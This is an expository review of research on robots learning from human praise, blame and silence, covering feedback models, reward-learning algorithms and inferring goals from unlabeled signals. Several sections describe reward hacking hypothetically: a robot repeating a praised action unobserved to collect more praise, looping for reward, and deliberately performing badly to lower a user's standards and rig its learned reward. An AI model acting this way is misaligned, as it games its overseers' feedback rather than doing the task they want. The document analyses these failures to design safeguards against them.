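Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train an animated character, usually a dog, to run towards objects as they appeared at the edges of the screen. People could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones:

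| Trainer usually responded to | Volunteers | Paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect actions | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Correct actions only | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Incorrect actions only | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers included members of dog-training groups, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, so the volunteers' column overstates how common this style is. The figures for paid workers come from three studies and include only sessions in which the character learned at least half of the task, which may have excluded some trainers who gave less feedback.

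Loftin and colleagues use a simple model to work out what silence means. Let *μ*⁺ be the probability that a trainer says nothing after an action they consider correct, *μ*⁻ the probability that they say nothing after one they consider incorrect, and *ε* the probability that they misjudge an action. Then

P(silence | correct) = (1 − *ε*)*μ*⁺ + *εμ*⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = *εμ*⁺ + (1 − *ε*)*μ*⁻

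A trainer who mostly gives rewards might have *μ*⁺ = 0.1, *μ*⁻ = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.05. This trainer stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so silence is about six times as likely after a mistake. The people in Austermann's pilot study did the opposite. Under the free rule, they were about 14 times as likely to stay silent after a good action as after a bad one. In the classification of Loftin and colleagues, the participants' average behaviour fits the style that responds only to incorrect actions, which accounts for only ten of the 746 sessions in the table.

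Austermann's program does learn what each user's silence means, but the result is useful later only if the user's style stays the same.

### Feedback depends on how well the robot usually does

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what they expect of the learner. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. They first heard that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw how such a dog behaved. A bad dog crossed the green area, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

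The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared people's responses to its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and blame it when it was not. Responses varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20, but the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two.

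MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the average value of what the learner normally does there. Suppose a household robot can leave the dishes on the table (worth 0), carry them out one at a time (worth 5) or carry them all on a tray (worth 10). If it usually leaves them, carrying them one at a time has an advantage of about +5 and gets praise. If it usually uses the tray, the same action has an advantage of about −5 and gets a complaint.

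The formula also predicts that praise will fade as the robot learns. Suppose the robot brings the tray with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the dishes. The advantage of bringing the tray is 10(1 − *p*), so it falls from 9 when *p* is 0.1 to 1 when *p* is 0.9. Over the same range, the advantage of leaving the dishes falls from −1 to −9. A user who comments only on what stands out will at first praise the robot for bringing the tray and later complain when it doesn't.

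The first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues contains some evidence of this shift. Trainers kept the same style in 84.7% of sessions, but the most common change, in ten of 144 sessions, was from mainly rewarding to responding to both correct and incorrect actions. The researchers suggest that these trainers began to single out mistakes once the dog was mostly acting correctly.

### A robot that mistakes silence for blame

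Suppose a user praises 22 of the robot's 24 good moves during the training task, and says nothing after the other two or after 14 of its 16 bad moves. Fourteen of the 16 silences are then labelled as blame, so the robot learns to interpret this user's silence as disapproval, which is correct for the training session.

The robot now has to learn where to put the newspaper, which the user wants on the kitchen table. It keeps an estimated value for each place, starting at zero. After each delivery, it moves the estimate for that place a fifth of the way towards +1 for praise or −1 for blame. After ten praised deliveries to the kitchen table, the table's estimate is 0.89.

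By then the user expects the newspaper on the table and stops commenting. The feedback model treats each silence as blame, so the table's estimate falls to 0.51, then 0.21, then −0.03. The robot has never tried the hall, so the hall's estimate is still zero, which is now higher than the table's. After three perfect deliveries without comment, the robot therefore leaves the newspaper in the hall.

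When the user complains, the robot returns to the table. The relieved user praises it, but soon takes the deliveries for granted again and goes quiet, and the robot lapses again. Better recognition would not help, because the robot detects the silence correctly, but the user now means "as usual" by it rather than "that was wrong", as before.

If the robot treated silence as a reward of zero, the estimate for the table would shrink towards zero without falling below it, and the hall would not become more attractive. However, the robot would learn nothing from this user's silence after real mistakes.

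It is unclear how often trainers stop praising completely. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 41 people trained a virtual dog that had seven perfect days in a row. Their praise for the steps towards the goal fell steadily but was still about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1 on the following day. However, participants had to set a slider after every step before they could continue. An owner at home can just stop talking, so this experiment may underestimate how far praise falls.

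Some robots can abandon a correct behaviour when the trainer praises it less strongly than before, even without any blame. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, an algorithm that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. They gave a small wheeled robot a rapid burst of rewards for staying still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below the predicted reward for driving forward.

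If a user scolds mistakes but ignores good work during training, the robot will interpret silence as approval. It may then count every action as a success while the user is out of the room. It should therefore treat silence as evidence only when it detects that the user is present and watching.

### Collecting praise without finishing the task

Even clear and consistent praise can mislead a robot that tries to maximise it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways a teacher might expect a learner to use feedback. A reward-maximising learner tries to get as much praise as it can, while an action-signalling learner (a later paper's term) treats praise as evidence that its action was correct.

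To tell the two apart, the researchers asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles. Each person watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock to scolding, doing nothing, praise and finally treats.

Suppose the teacher gives 0.5 for a good step, −0.5 for a step into the garden and 1 for entering the house. From the last tile before the house, the dog can go in, earn 1 and end the round. Or it can step into the garden (−0.5), return to an earlier part of the path (+0.5) and walk the two steps back (+0.5 each). This loop earns a net 1.0 and returns the dog to the same tile, so it can repeat the loop.

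Whether circling is better than entering the house depends on how much the learner values later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, circling for ever is worth 2.09, compared with 1 for entering the house. If each step reduces it by 20%, circling is worth only 0.81, so the dog goes in. A robot that plans further ahead is therefore more likely to get stuck circling.

Thirty-six of the 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers judged the loops through the garden partly by the participants' views of what a dog would like, and 35 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. A group of 16 people created an even simpler loop. They tended to praise any step on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the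 house when describing the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal.

Ho and colleagues then checked whether the loops disappeared as a dog improved. In one experiment, 37 people trained a dog that had two perfect days and then walked a six-step loop. Their feedback for the loop added up to +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. In another experiment, with seven perfect days, the average total was +0.19, which did not differ significantly from zero. People had therefore removed much of the incentive for that loop, but only after a long period of perfect behaviour, and a real reward-maximising learner could have started circling much earlier.

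Ho and colleagues conclude that people mainly use reward and punishment to communicate. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) later supported this, finding that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

This is a problem for Austermann and Yamada's plan to use the feedback model as a basis for reinforcement learning. A robot that is laying the table could hear "good" when it puts down a plate, then remove the plate while nobody is looking and put it down again for more praise. The training task will not reveal this problem, because each round of games like "Find Same Images" ends after one choice, so the robot cannot undo an action and repeat it. Ho and colleagues point out that the two kinds of learner behave identically when the task is just to choose one of several actions.

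The solution is to change how the robot uses praise. An action-signalling learner considers many possible behaviours that the teacher might want and asks how well each would explain the feedback so far:

P(*π*\* | *h*) ∝ P(*π*\*) × Π P(*f*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *π*\*)

Here *π*\* is a behaviour the teacher might want, *h* is the history of the lesson, and *f*ᵢ is the feedback for action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ. Repeating a praised step gives the robot more evidence that the step is right, but no reason to go back and do it again.

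### How the robot shapes its trainer

The trainer also learns about the robot. In *Mutual Adaptation to Mind Mapping in Human-Agent Interaction* (2002), Yamada and Tomohiro Yamaguchi had already proposed a game in which a user and a lifelike computer character gradually learn to read each other's state of mind from their expressions. In Austermann's training task, the robot's behaviour is mostly scripted, but the user still adapts to it.

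People notice how good a learner is. In the experiment with the improving dog, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its programmed ability at an average of 0.95. A user will therefore probably expect more of the robot as its planned errors become rarer.

The program could mislabel reactions if they depend on how well the robot has been playing. In Connect Four, a user who has watched the AIBO play badly may praise a mediocre move and later scold the same move when the robot seems to have improved. The program would give both reactions the same label. Using only the best and worst moves in the script might avoid this. An action's advantage is its value minus *V*, an average over the values of the robot's possible actions, so the best action can never have a negative advantage and the worst can never have a positive one. Improvement may weaken the user's reactions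 to these moves, but it should not reverse them.

Users also adapt to how a robot responds. Many of Sophie's teachers tried the object messages at first but stopped when these seemed to have no special effect. The number of general feedback messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to decline. Some participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

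The AIBO's scripted replies have a different effect, because the robot thanks the user or looks sorry whatever signal the user gives. Every signal appears to work, so users have no reason to abandon an unclear one. This helps the robot record natural behaviour, but it also prevents the useful half of mutual adaptation, in which people learn which signals are hard for the robot to interpret. They will learn this only later, when the robot's responses depend on the feedback model and are sometimes wrong.

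The robot's waiting signals can also change how the user responds. When it wags its tail and looks at the user, someone who would normally ignore a correct move may say "good" out of politeness. The program then underestimates how often this user is silent after correct moves. The designer could leave out the waiting signal in some rounds and compare the user's behaviour with and without it.

There is less evidence that a robot can change a trainer's style by seeming hurt. Loftin and colleagues had the virtual dog cry out when trainers punished it. In those sessions, 24% of trainers mainly used rewards, compared with 10% to 14% in the ordinary versions. The differences between conditions were not significant, and the researchers could not tell whether all the trainers had their speakers on.

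### When a robot can influence its own reward

This two-way influence becomes more serious when the robot chooses its actions to gain reward. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg study agents that learn what their reward should be while trying to maximise it. They describe reward learning as a process that assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on the agent's history of interactions.

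The agent can rig this process if its behaviour can change which reward function the process will produce on average. Suppose the household robot's rule is "the user wants whatever he or she praises". If the robot has been bringing the tray, the user will probably complain when it carries out one dish. If it has left the dishes on the table for a week, the user may be relieved enough to praise it for carrying out one. The robot will then conclude that the user wants it to carry one dish. If this is also easier than bringing the tray, a robot that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to do badly first.

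Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger condition, under which the process is uninfluenceable:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all possible environments *μ*

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is the history, and *μ* is one possible version of the world, including what the user wants. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent can learn more about which world it is in, but its actions cannot change which reward function is right in each world. Such a process is provably impossible to rig. In the example, the robot would have to treat the user's wish for a clear table as a fact to discover, and take its own lazy week into account when interpreting the praise.

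Scripting the robot's moves during the training task avoids the incentive for it to choose behaviour that would produce a more convenient feedback model. The robot's behaviour still influences how the user reacts, but the designer has fixed the goal and the schedule of errors, and the labels come from the program's own evaluation of each move.

The protection ends when the robot starts learning real tasks, because it then chooses its own actions and the user's reactions determine its reward. Austermann's method for learning new expressions after training would also let those actions change the feedback model itself. Freezing the model would prevent this but also stop it from adapting further, and the user's standards could still shift with the robot's performance.

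The studies of human teaching described here report no cases of a robot deliberately lowering its user's standards. A simple learner is more likely to run into problems by accident, as in the newspaper example.

### Adapting the robot to the trainer

One remedy is to model the trainer's teaching style. Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm called SABL, which uses their silence model to estimate which action the trainer wants. Another version, I-SABL, also infers the trainer's style. It finds situations where explicit feedback has already made the correct action clear, then checks whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct or incorrect actions.

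In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward and averaged it. SABL ignored silence in that study, so the gain came from treating feedback as evidence about the correct action. The second study tested the value of inferring the trainer's style, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer actions than SABL to learn the whole task. However, about three quarters of those sessions began with a trainer who mainly used rewards, which is where interpreting silence helps most. The benefit would probably be smaller for trainers who respond to every action.

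This remedy requires nothing extra of the user, so in principle the interaction stays just as natural. However, the participants trained the dog with simple reward and punishment controls, and the algorithms assumed that a trainer's style stays constant. After Austermann's training task, a robot could start with good estimates of *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻, but it would have to update them as the user comes to expect more.

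MacGlashan and colleagues took a different approach with an algorithm called COACH, which assumes that feedback measures improvement over the robot's current behaviour. After feedback *f*, it changes the parameters *θ* of the robot's policy by

Δ*θ* = *α* × *f* × ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) / *π*(*s*, *a*)

where *α* is the learning rate, *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∇*π* is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability. Any praise makes the action more likely, however weak it is, and silence changes nothing. If the robot with the newspaper used COACH and counted silence as zero, it would keep going to the kitchen table.

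The wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. The experiment shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but the trainer was one of the researchers and used a game controller with three levels of feedback. An untrained owner might not get the same results by talking to the robot.

Another remedy is to let the trainer teach in several ways. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues combined instructions about the correct action with numerical ratings of what the learner had just done. The learner had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding prohibited areas. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% ratings gave the best compromise between reaching the goal and obeying the rules.

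The teachers in this experiment were computer models, so the 70:30 ratio is not a recommendation for human teachers. When a simulated teacher gave far-sighted ratings that depended on the learner's current behaviour, learners tended either to reach the goal but break rules or to obey the rules but miss the goal. Ratings that compared each action with a fixed standard worked better.

Hsiung and colleagues cite earlier work in which most people chose to mix instructions and ratings, so this remedy may suit the way people naturally teach. But the user must know the correct action and name it in a way the robot understands, so users who only know that something went wrong can't give an instruction.

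Comparing two attempts is more restrictive, but it gives the user a clear standard. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2023), people taught a robot to catch a ball in a cup, either by giving each attempt a star rating or by choosing the better of two attempts. The robot learned faster from the choices, and a follow-up study attributed the difference to how well people gave the two kinds of feedback. Users did not rate either experience significantly better. A comparison should also reduce the effect of rising expectations, since the user judges both attempts by the same standard. However, the user has to watch two attempts before responding, which makes the feedback much less spontaneous than ordinary praise.

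### Training the trainer

The remaining option is to teach people to give the feedback the algorithm needs. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested this in *Training People to Reward Robots* with two groups of ten beginners. Everyone used a slider to give eight rewards for movements of a robot arm, then practised on exercises that gradually became harder. During practice, a second bar showed the ideal reward for each movement to one group but not to the control group.

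The practice task was to move the arm to a point. Everyone also taught a second skill, moving the arm to a line, before and after the exercises, but received no guidance on it. The changes in the guided group were:

| Change after guidance | Practised skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards people gave | 83% lower | 64% lower |
| Error in the robot's movements | 89% lower (*p* = 0.013) | 70% lower (*p* = 0.27) |

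The control group did not improve significantly. Guidance therefore helped people teach the practised skill, and their rewards for the new one also became more accurate. But the evidence that the robot learned the new skill better is weak, because the 70% that Sun and colleagues present as an improvement in their abstract was not statistically significant. They suggest that several movements could earn the same total reward in that task, so more accurate rewards did not always lead to the expected path.

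The reported *p*-values for the rewards, about 10⁻¹³ for the practised skill and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the new one, are also suspiciously small, because a paired Wilcoxon test on ten people cannot give a value below about 0.002. The researchers probably counted each of the 80 rewards as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence because rewards from the same person are not independent.

This approach is the least natural for the trainer. In one exercise, the movement that reached the target had the lowest ideal reward, −100, because the reward formula penalises large movements. Most people would praise a robot for reaching the target, so the participants had to learn not to. That training may be reasonable for a worker who programs robot arms, but Austermann wanted to spare household users this kind of effort.

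A household robot could ask much less of its user. It might explain once that it can't tell whether silence means "fine" or "wrong", and ask the user to speak up if it changes a correct habit. It could also ask "is this still right?" when the user stops commenting on something they used to praise. In the newspaper example, one question after the first silent delivery would prevent the trip to the hall.

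## Could the robot learn the signals without knowing the goal?

The training task works because the program is given the goal of the game and can use it to label the user's reactions. Learning the signals during a new robot's first real chore would be more convenient for its owner, but a robot that starts without knowing the goal or the signals could get both wrong in a way that no feedback would correct.

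### Two moves and two sounds

Suppose a robot can leave the newspaper on the kitchen table or in the hall. The user says "mm" when it goes on the table and "oh" when it goes in the hall. Two explanations fit:

- The user wants the newspaper on the table, "mm" is praise and "oh" is blame.
- The user wants the newspaper in the hall, "mm" is blame and "oh" is praise.

Allowing for slips does not help. If the user makes the wrong sound with probability *ε*, and does so *k* times in *n* deliveries, both explanations give the recorded sounds the same probability, *ε*ᵏ(1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the robot's relative confidence in the two explanations therefore never changes:

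P(table | sounds) / P(hall | sounds) = P(table) / P(hall)

A robot that starts undecided will still be undecided after a thousand deliveries. If it settles on the second explanation, it will keep leaving the newspaper in the hall and take every "oh" as encouragement.

A robot that knows the goal can quickly tell which sounds mean praise and which mean blame. If the user gives the wrong signal 10% of the time, one delivery makes the correct meaning of the sounds nine times as likely as the reverse, and a second consistent delivery makes it 81 times as likely. Austermann's games need dozens of rounds only because people use so many different expressions.

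A third place can also break the tie. Suppose the robot can use the bedroom too, and the user wants exactly one of the three places. The user says "mm" for the table and "oh" for both the hall and the bedroom. If the goal were the hall, "oh" would be praise in the hall and blame in the bedroom. Each sound has a single meaning only if the goal is the table, so the robot can work out the goal and the meaning of the signals together.

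This assumes that only one place is right. If the robot must also consider the goal "anywhere except the table", the reversed explanation fits again. Without a known goal, the robot needs some other assumption that rules out the reversal.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a general version of this problem exists. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants by watching what the person does. They model the person with a reward function *R*, which represents the person's wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The program observes only the resulting behaviour, or policy, *π* = *p*(*R*).

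Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So a person who always fetches coffee might want tea, or nothing at all, and fetch coffee regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. For any explanation (*p*, *R*), there is a reversed one (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the opposite and the planner does the opposite of what *p* would do. The reversals cancel, because −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone who pursues their goals from someone who reliably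 works against them.

The result assumes that the observer has complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and environment, so more observation would not help. But it also lets the planner be any rule at all, which is far more freedom than we would normally allow when interpreting a person. The argument about simplicity requires a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, but the reversal does not depend on this.

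The theorem also applies to feedback, since praising and scolding are behaviour. The planner is then the rule that turns the user's goal into sounds, and if that rule can be anything, the sounds fit any goal. To narrow down the goals, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want or how sensibly they pursue it. Austermann's assumption that users praise good moves and scold bad ones is an example.

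Learning the signals requires assumptions even when the robot knows the goal. The training task shows how a user reacts when the goal is to match pictures. Applying what the robot learned to tidying the kitchen requires the further assumption that the same sounds will mean the same things there.

### Finding the goal that makes the signals consistent

Starting with a few signals whose meaning is known can break the symmetry. In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) built a system that estimates the task and the teacher's way of giving feedback at the same time. The known signals give it some evidence about the task, and its estimate of the task then helps it interpret unfamiliar words. In computational experiments, it learned the task from noisy and ambiguous feedback, and it needed less training when it chose informative actions.

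Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), did without known signals. Their program has a list of possible goals and looks for the one under which the user's signals are most consistent. They illustrate this with a T-shaped corridor. The robot can move up and down the stem or left and right along the top, and the user wants it to reach one of the two ends. If the user wants the left end and uses one sound, X, for approval and another, Y, for disapproval, the program's labels are:

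| Move | Sound | If the goal is the left end | If the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the stem | X | Praise | Praise |
| Down the stem | Y | Blame | Blame |
| Left along the top | X | Praise | Blame |
| Right along the top | Y | Blame | Praise |

If the robot only moves along the top, it faces the same symmetry as in the newspaper example. If it only moves along the stem, it learns what the sounds mean but not which end the user wants. When it moves along both, each sound has one meaning if the goal is the left end, but two if the goal is the right end. The stem is in effect a small training task inside the real one, because the same moves are good there whichever end is the goal.

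Real signals vary, so the program cannot rely on checking whether two sounds are identical. For each candidate goal, it labels all the signals so far as "correct" or "incorrect" and trains a classifier on them. It tests the classifier by leaving out one signal at a time, training on the rest, and measuring how well it predicts the missing signal's label. The true goal's labels should separate the signals into two fairly distinct groups, while a wrong goal's labels should mix them. The program accepts a goal once its score is more than nine times that of every rival, then starts the next task with the resulting labels.

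The robot also has to choose its moves carefully. When it always headed for the most likely goal, it rarely collected enough evidence to distinguish the candidates. Grizou and colleagues sent it where the expected signal differed most between candidate goals, accounting for uncertainty about both the goal and the signals' meanings. This worked better than considering only uncertainty about the goal.

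### How well the consistency method worked

Grizou and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid, where any square could be the goal. The robot could move in four directions or stay still. The researchers measured signal quality by how accurately a classifier trained with the correct labels could tell the signals apart. With artificial signals of over 90% quality, the program completed more than 30 successive tasks on average in 500 steps. When the quality was below 60%, it could not identify even the first goal in that time.

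The researchers also used recordings of people's brain activity as they watched a device make correct and incorrect moves. In one run with signals of 80% quality, the program identified its first goal after 85 steps and its second after 134. Conventional calibration would have taken 400 steps before the user could start the first task.

In both calibration and Austermann's training task, the program has the correct labels and collects examples before normal use. In these tests, a program calibrated on 200 to 400 examples got the first goal right in 23% to 76% of runs, depending mainly on signal quality, while the joint method made no mistakes. But only the joint method kept learning from later signals, so a fairer comparison would let both do so.

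Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, then tested the approach live with eight people. The participants could control the device without prior calibration, and comparisons with earlier results suggested that it performed about as well as with standard calibration. The study was small, but it provides evidence that the method works outside recorded data.

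The method also works with speech. Grizou's *An intriguing AI paradigm* describes a robot that used spoken feedback to learn how a user wanted it to arrange cubes. The user could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, and the robot did not know beforehand what either word meant. The performance tests for this task used recorded words and a simulated robot.

Ordinary praise would be harder, because its wording varies so much. An expression used only once gives the robot no evidence about the goal, since either label is consistent with it. If a wrong goal effectively assigns labels at random, the chance that all *k* uses of one expression get the same label is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1 for a single use, 1/2 for two uses and 1/16 for five. The robot therefore learns the goal mainly from expressions that the user repeats, and most people have a few favourites.

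The list of possible goals also has to include the right one. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames* (2014), states this assumption explicitly. If the right goal is missing, the program may choose whichever wrong goal makes the signals look most consistent. A short list could cover the places a household robot might put the newspaper, but a useful list for "tidy the room" would be much harder to write.

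Users must also be consistent. If a user scolds good moves that disobey an instruction, the true goal will look less consistent with the user's signals than it should. In Austermann's method, this produces false labels, but here it can also lead the robot to the wrong goal. The program then relabels its earlier signals to fit that goal and carries the error into the next task.

### Learning instructions from known feedback

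*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which the robot does not know what the user's instructions mean but can evaluate its own actions using a programmed reward function, feedback of known meaning, or both. This breaks the symmetry because the robot already understands that source of reward.

Suppose a user points left at three different junctions in a maze. At each one, the robot turns left and receives praise, which raises its preference for turning left at that junction by 0.1. Each time, the program also adds 0.1 to a separate record of what the gesture means, so the link between pointing left and turning left grows to 0.3. At a fourth junction, the robot can follow the gesture if it has no experience there. If it has experience there, it uses either its knowledge of the junction or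 its interpretation of the gesture, whichever gives the clearer answer.

Najar and colleagues found, in simulation and on a real robot, that this made learning faster and reduced the number of teaching signals. However, the robot has to recognise which signals are instructions, and it can misinterpret them when several actions are equally good. If two routes are equally short and the robot learns the one on the right, it may conclude that pointing left means "turn right".

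The method complements Austermann's training task more than it replaces it, because it does not discover what praise and blame mean. A robot could first learn to recognise a user's praise and blame in a game, then use that feedback to learn the user's gestures during real chores.

### Assumptions about how feedback arises

In 2021, Xie and colleagues introduced the term interaction-grounded learning for problems in which a program acts, receives feedback, and must infer a hidden reward from that feedback. Their original formulation assumes that the situation and the action affect the feedback only by changing the reward. If this holds for a household robot, a user's approval sounds the same whether the robot has fetched a cup or closed a door. The program can therefore look for one rule that turns feedback into reward across many situations.

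With that assumption alone, the robot still cannot tell which kind of feedback is praise. It needs more information, such as that random actions usually fail. In "Find Same Images", a robot that guessed among six pictures would be right about ten times in 60. If the user reacted to every guess, the sound heard about ten times would be praise and the one heard about 50 times would be blame. This works only while the robot chooses at random, because a robot that has learned the game gets more praise than blame.

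People often break the main assumption, which is that feedback depends only on whether the action was right. For example, a user's choice to say "not the teapot" also depends on which action the robot took. Researchers later extended interaction-grounded learning to feedback that contains information about the action, but their large experiments used labelled datasets instead of people teaching a robot. MacGlashan and colleagues found that feedback can also depend on the learner's past performance, so a robot using a rule that ignores past performance would misread some feedback.

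### Learning a person's errors from known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested a two-step approach similar to Austermann's. Their program first learns a person's systematic errors from how they act in tasks with a known reward. It then looks for a reward that, given those errors, would explain the same person's behaviour in tasks where the reward is unknown. The first step breaks the symmetry, but the second works only if the person makes the same kinds of errors in both sets of tasks.

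The "people" were 12 simulated agents in grids with good and bad squares. Some considered only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation, and others misjudged risk. Half of the 12 also acted partly at random. Shah and colleagues used 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it followed the inferred reward:

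| How the program modelled the agent | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it acts perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed it acts well with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned its errors from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned its errors and rewards together, starting from a model of perfect behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned both together without that starting point | 2.6% |

Knowing the rewards helped the program, but starting by assuming that people act fairly sensibly helped almost as much. Knowing the rewards made the biggest difference for the two types of agent that gave in to temptation and also acted partly at random. For these agents, the program scored about 98% to 99% with known rewards and 76% to 77% when it learned everything together.

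The last row shows how serious the symmetry is in practice. When the agent acted perfectly, the program without a starting point predicted 72.4% of the agent's moves correctly after the walls of the grid had changed, compared with 62.0% for the program trained on known rewards. Yet the reward the first program inferred was almost useless. A household robot could likewise become very good at predicting when its owner will say "oh" without learning whether "oh" is praise.

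Shah and colleagues also found that the program performed much worse because it used a neural network that only approximates planning, which it needed to learn arbitrary errors. When the agent acted perfectly, the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact model of perfect planning scored 98.1%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the errors.

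That conclusion seems too strong given their full results. The exact model did better for all six agents that did not act randomly, but worse for five of the six that did. Its average across all 12 was only 71.9%. An exact model that allowed for random behaviour might have beaten both, but Shah and colleagues do not report results for one.

A robot can learn about someone's preferences from their errors, but only if it already has a good model of those errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the robot can't infer their preference from their route. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a robot that already knows the person is optimistic can infer which reward they prefer.

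These results give some support to the idea of learning how a person behaves under a known goal, but they do not show how well it would work for feedback. The agents were simulated, and no owner could provide 7,000 examples. But a feedback model should need far fewer, because distinguishing praise from blame is much simpler than modelling how someone plans a route.

### Is a known goal worth the trouble?

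A training task takes up the designer's and the user's time, and it usually involves a pretence. With joint learning, the robot really is learning the task, so no pretence is needed and the training time also produces useful work.

Joint learning may not take many more moves than learning with a known goal. The run with brain signals took 85 steps to find one goal among 25, while Austermann recorded roughly 70 robot actions per person across her four tasks. These figures are not directly comparable, since speech is clearer than brain activity but also more varied. Still, they suggest that the main drawback of joint learning is that it requires specifying the possible goals and making stronger assumptions about the user.

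The early part of the interaction would also feel different. Austermann's AIBO can respond appropriately from the first move, but a robot that does not know the goal cannot do so reliably and may make odd moves just to tell the possibilities apart. Grizou and colleagues point out that people may change their signals if they think a robot does not understand them, whereas their method assumes that each signal's meaning stays fixed.

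A household robot would probably do best to learn the user's most common signals in a few rounds with a known goal, and the rest during real tasks. If a language model interpreted the ordinary words, the known goal would be most useful for learning what touches, private phrases and tones of voice mean.

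## Does what the robot learns in training hold in other tasks?

The training task is worth doing only if a person's feedback in a short, safe game resembles their feedback when the robot does real work. Austermann explicitly requires this similarity for training on a screen. The user has to use the same signals with the same meanings in both settings.

A familiar signal that changes meaning does more harm than a new signal. The robot may ignore something unfamiliar because no stored model fits it, but it will confidently misread a familiar signal that now means something else. Suppose a feedback model is right about 96% of familiar reactions, as Austermann's was within the training tasks. If a fifth of the reactions in the kitchen are unfamiliar and the robot guesses at those, its accuracy falls to about 87%. If a tenth of the familiar ones have also switched between praise and blame, it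 falls to about 79%. Even if the robot ignored the unfamiliar reactions, about 13% of the rewards it used would still be wrong, compared with 4% before.

### Favourite phrases across four tasks

In the study with four games, four of the ten participants kept the same favourite expression of praise in every task, and five kept the same favourite expression of blame. For eight participants, the overall favourite for praise was among their three most frequent expressions in each task, and the same was true of blame for six. Most of the changes in favourite occurred in Connect Four, where people were unsure of their judgement.

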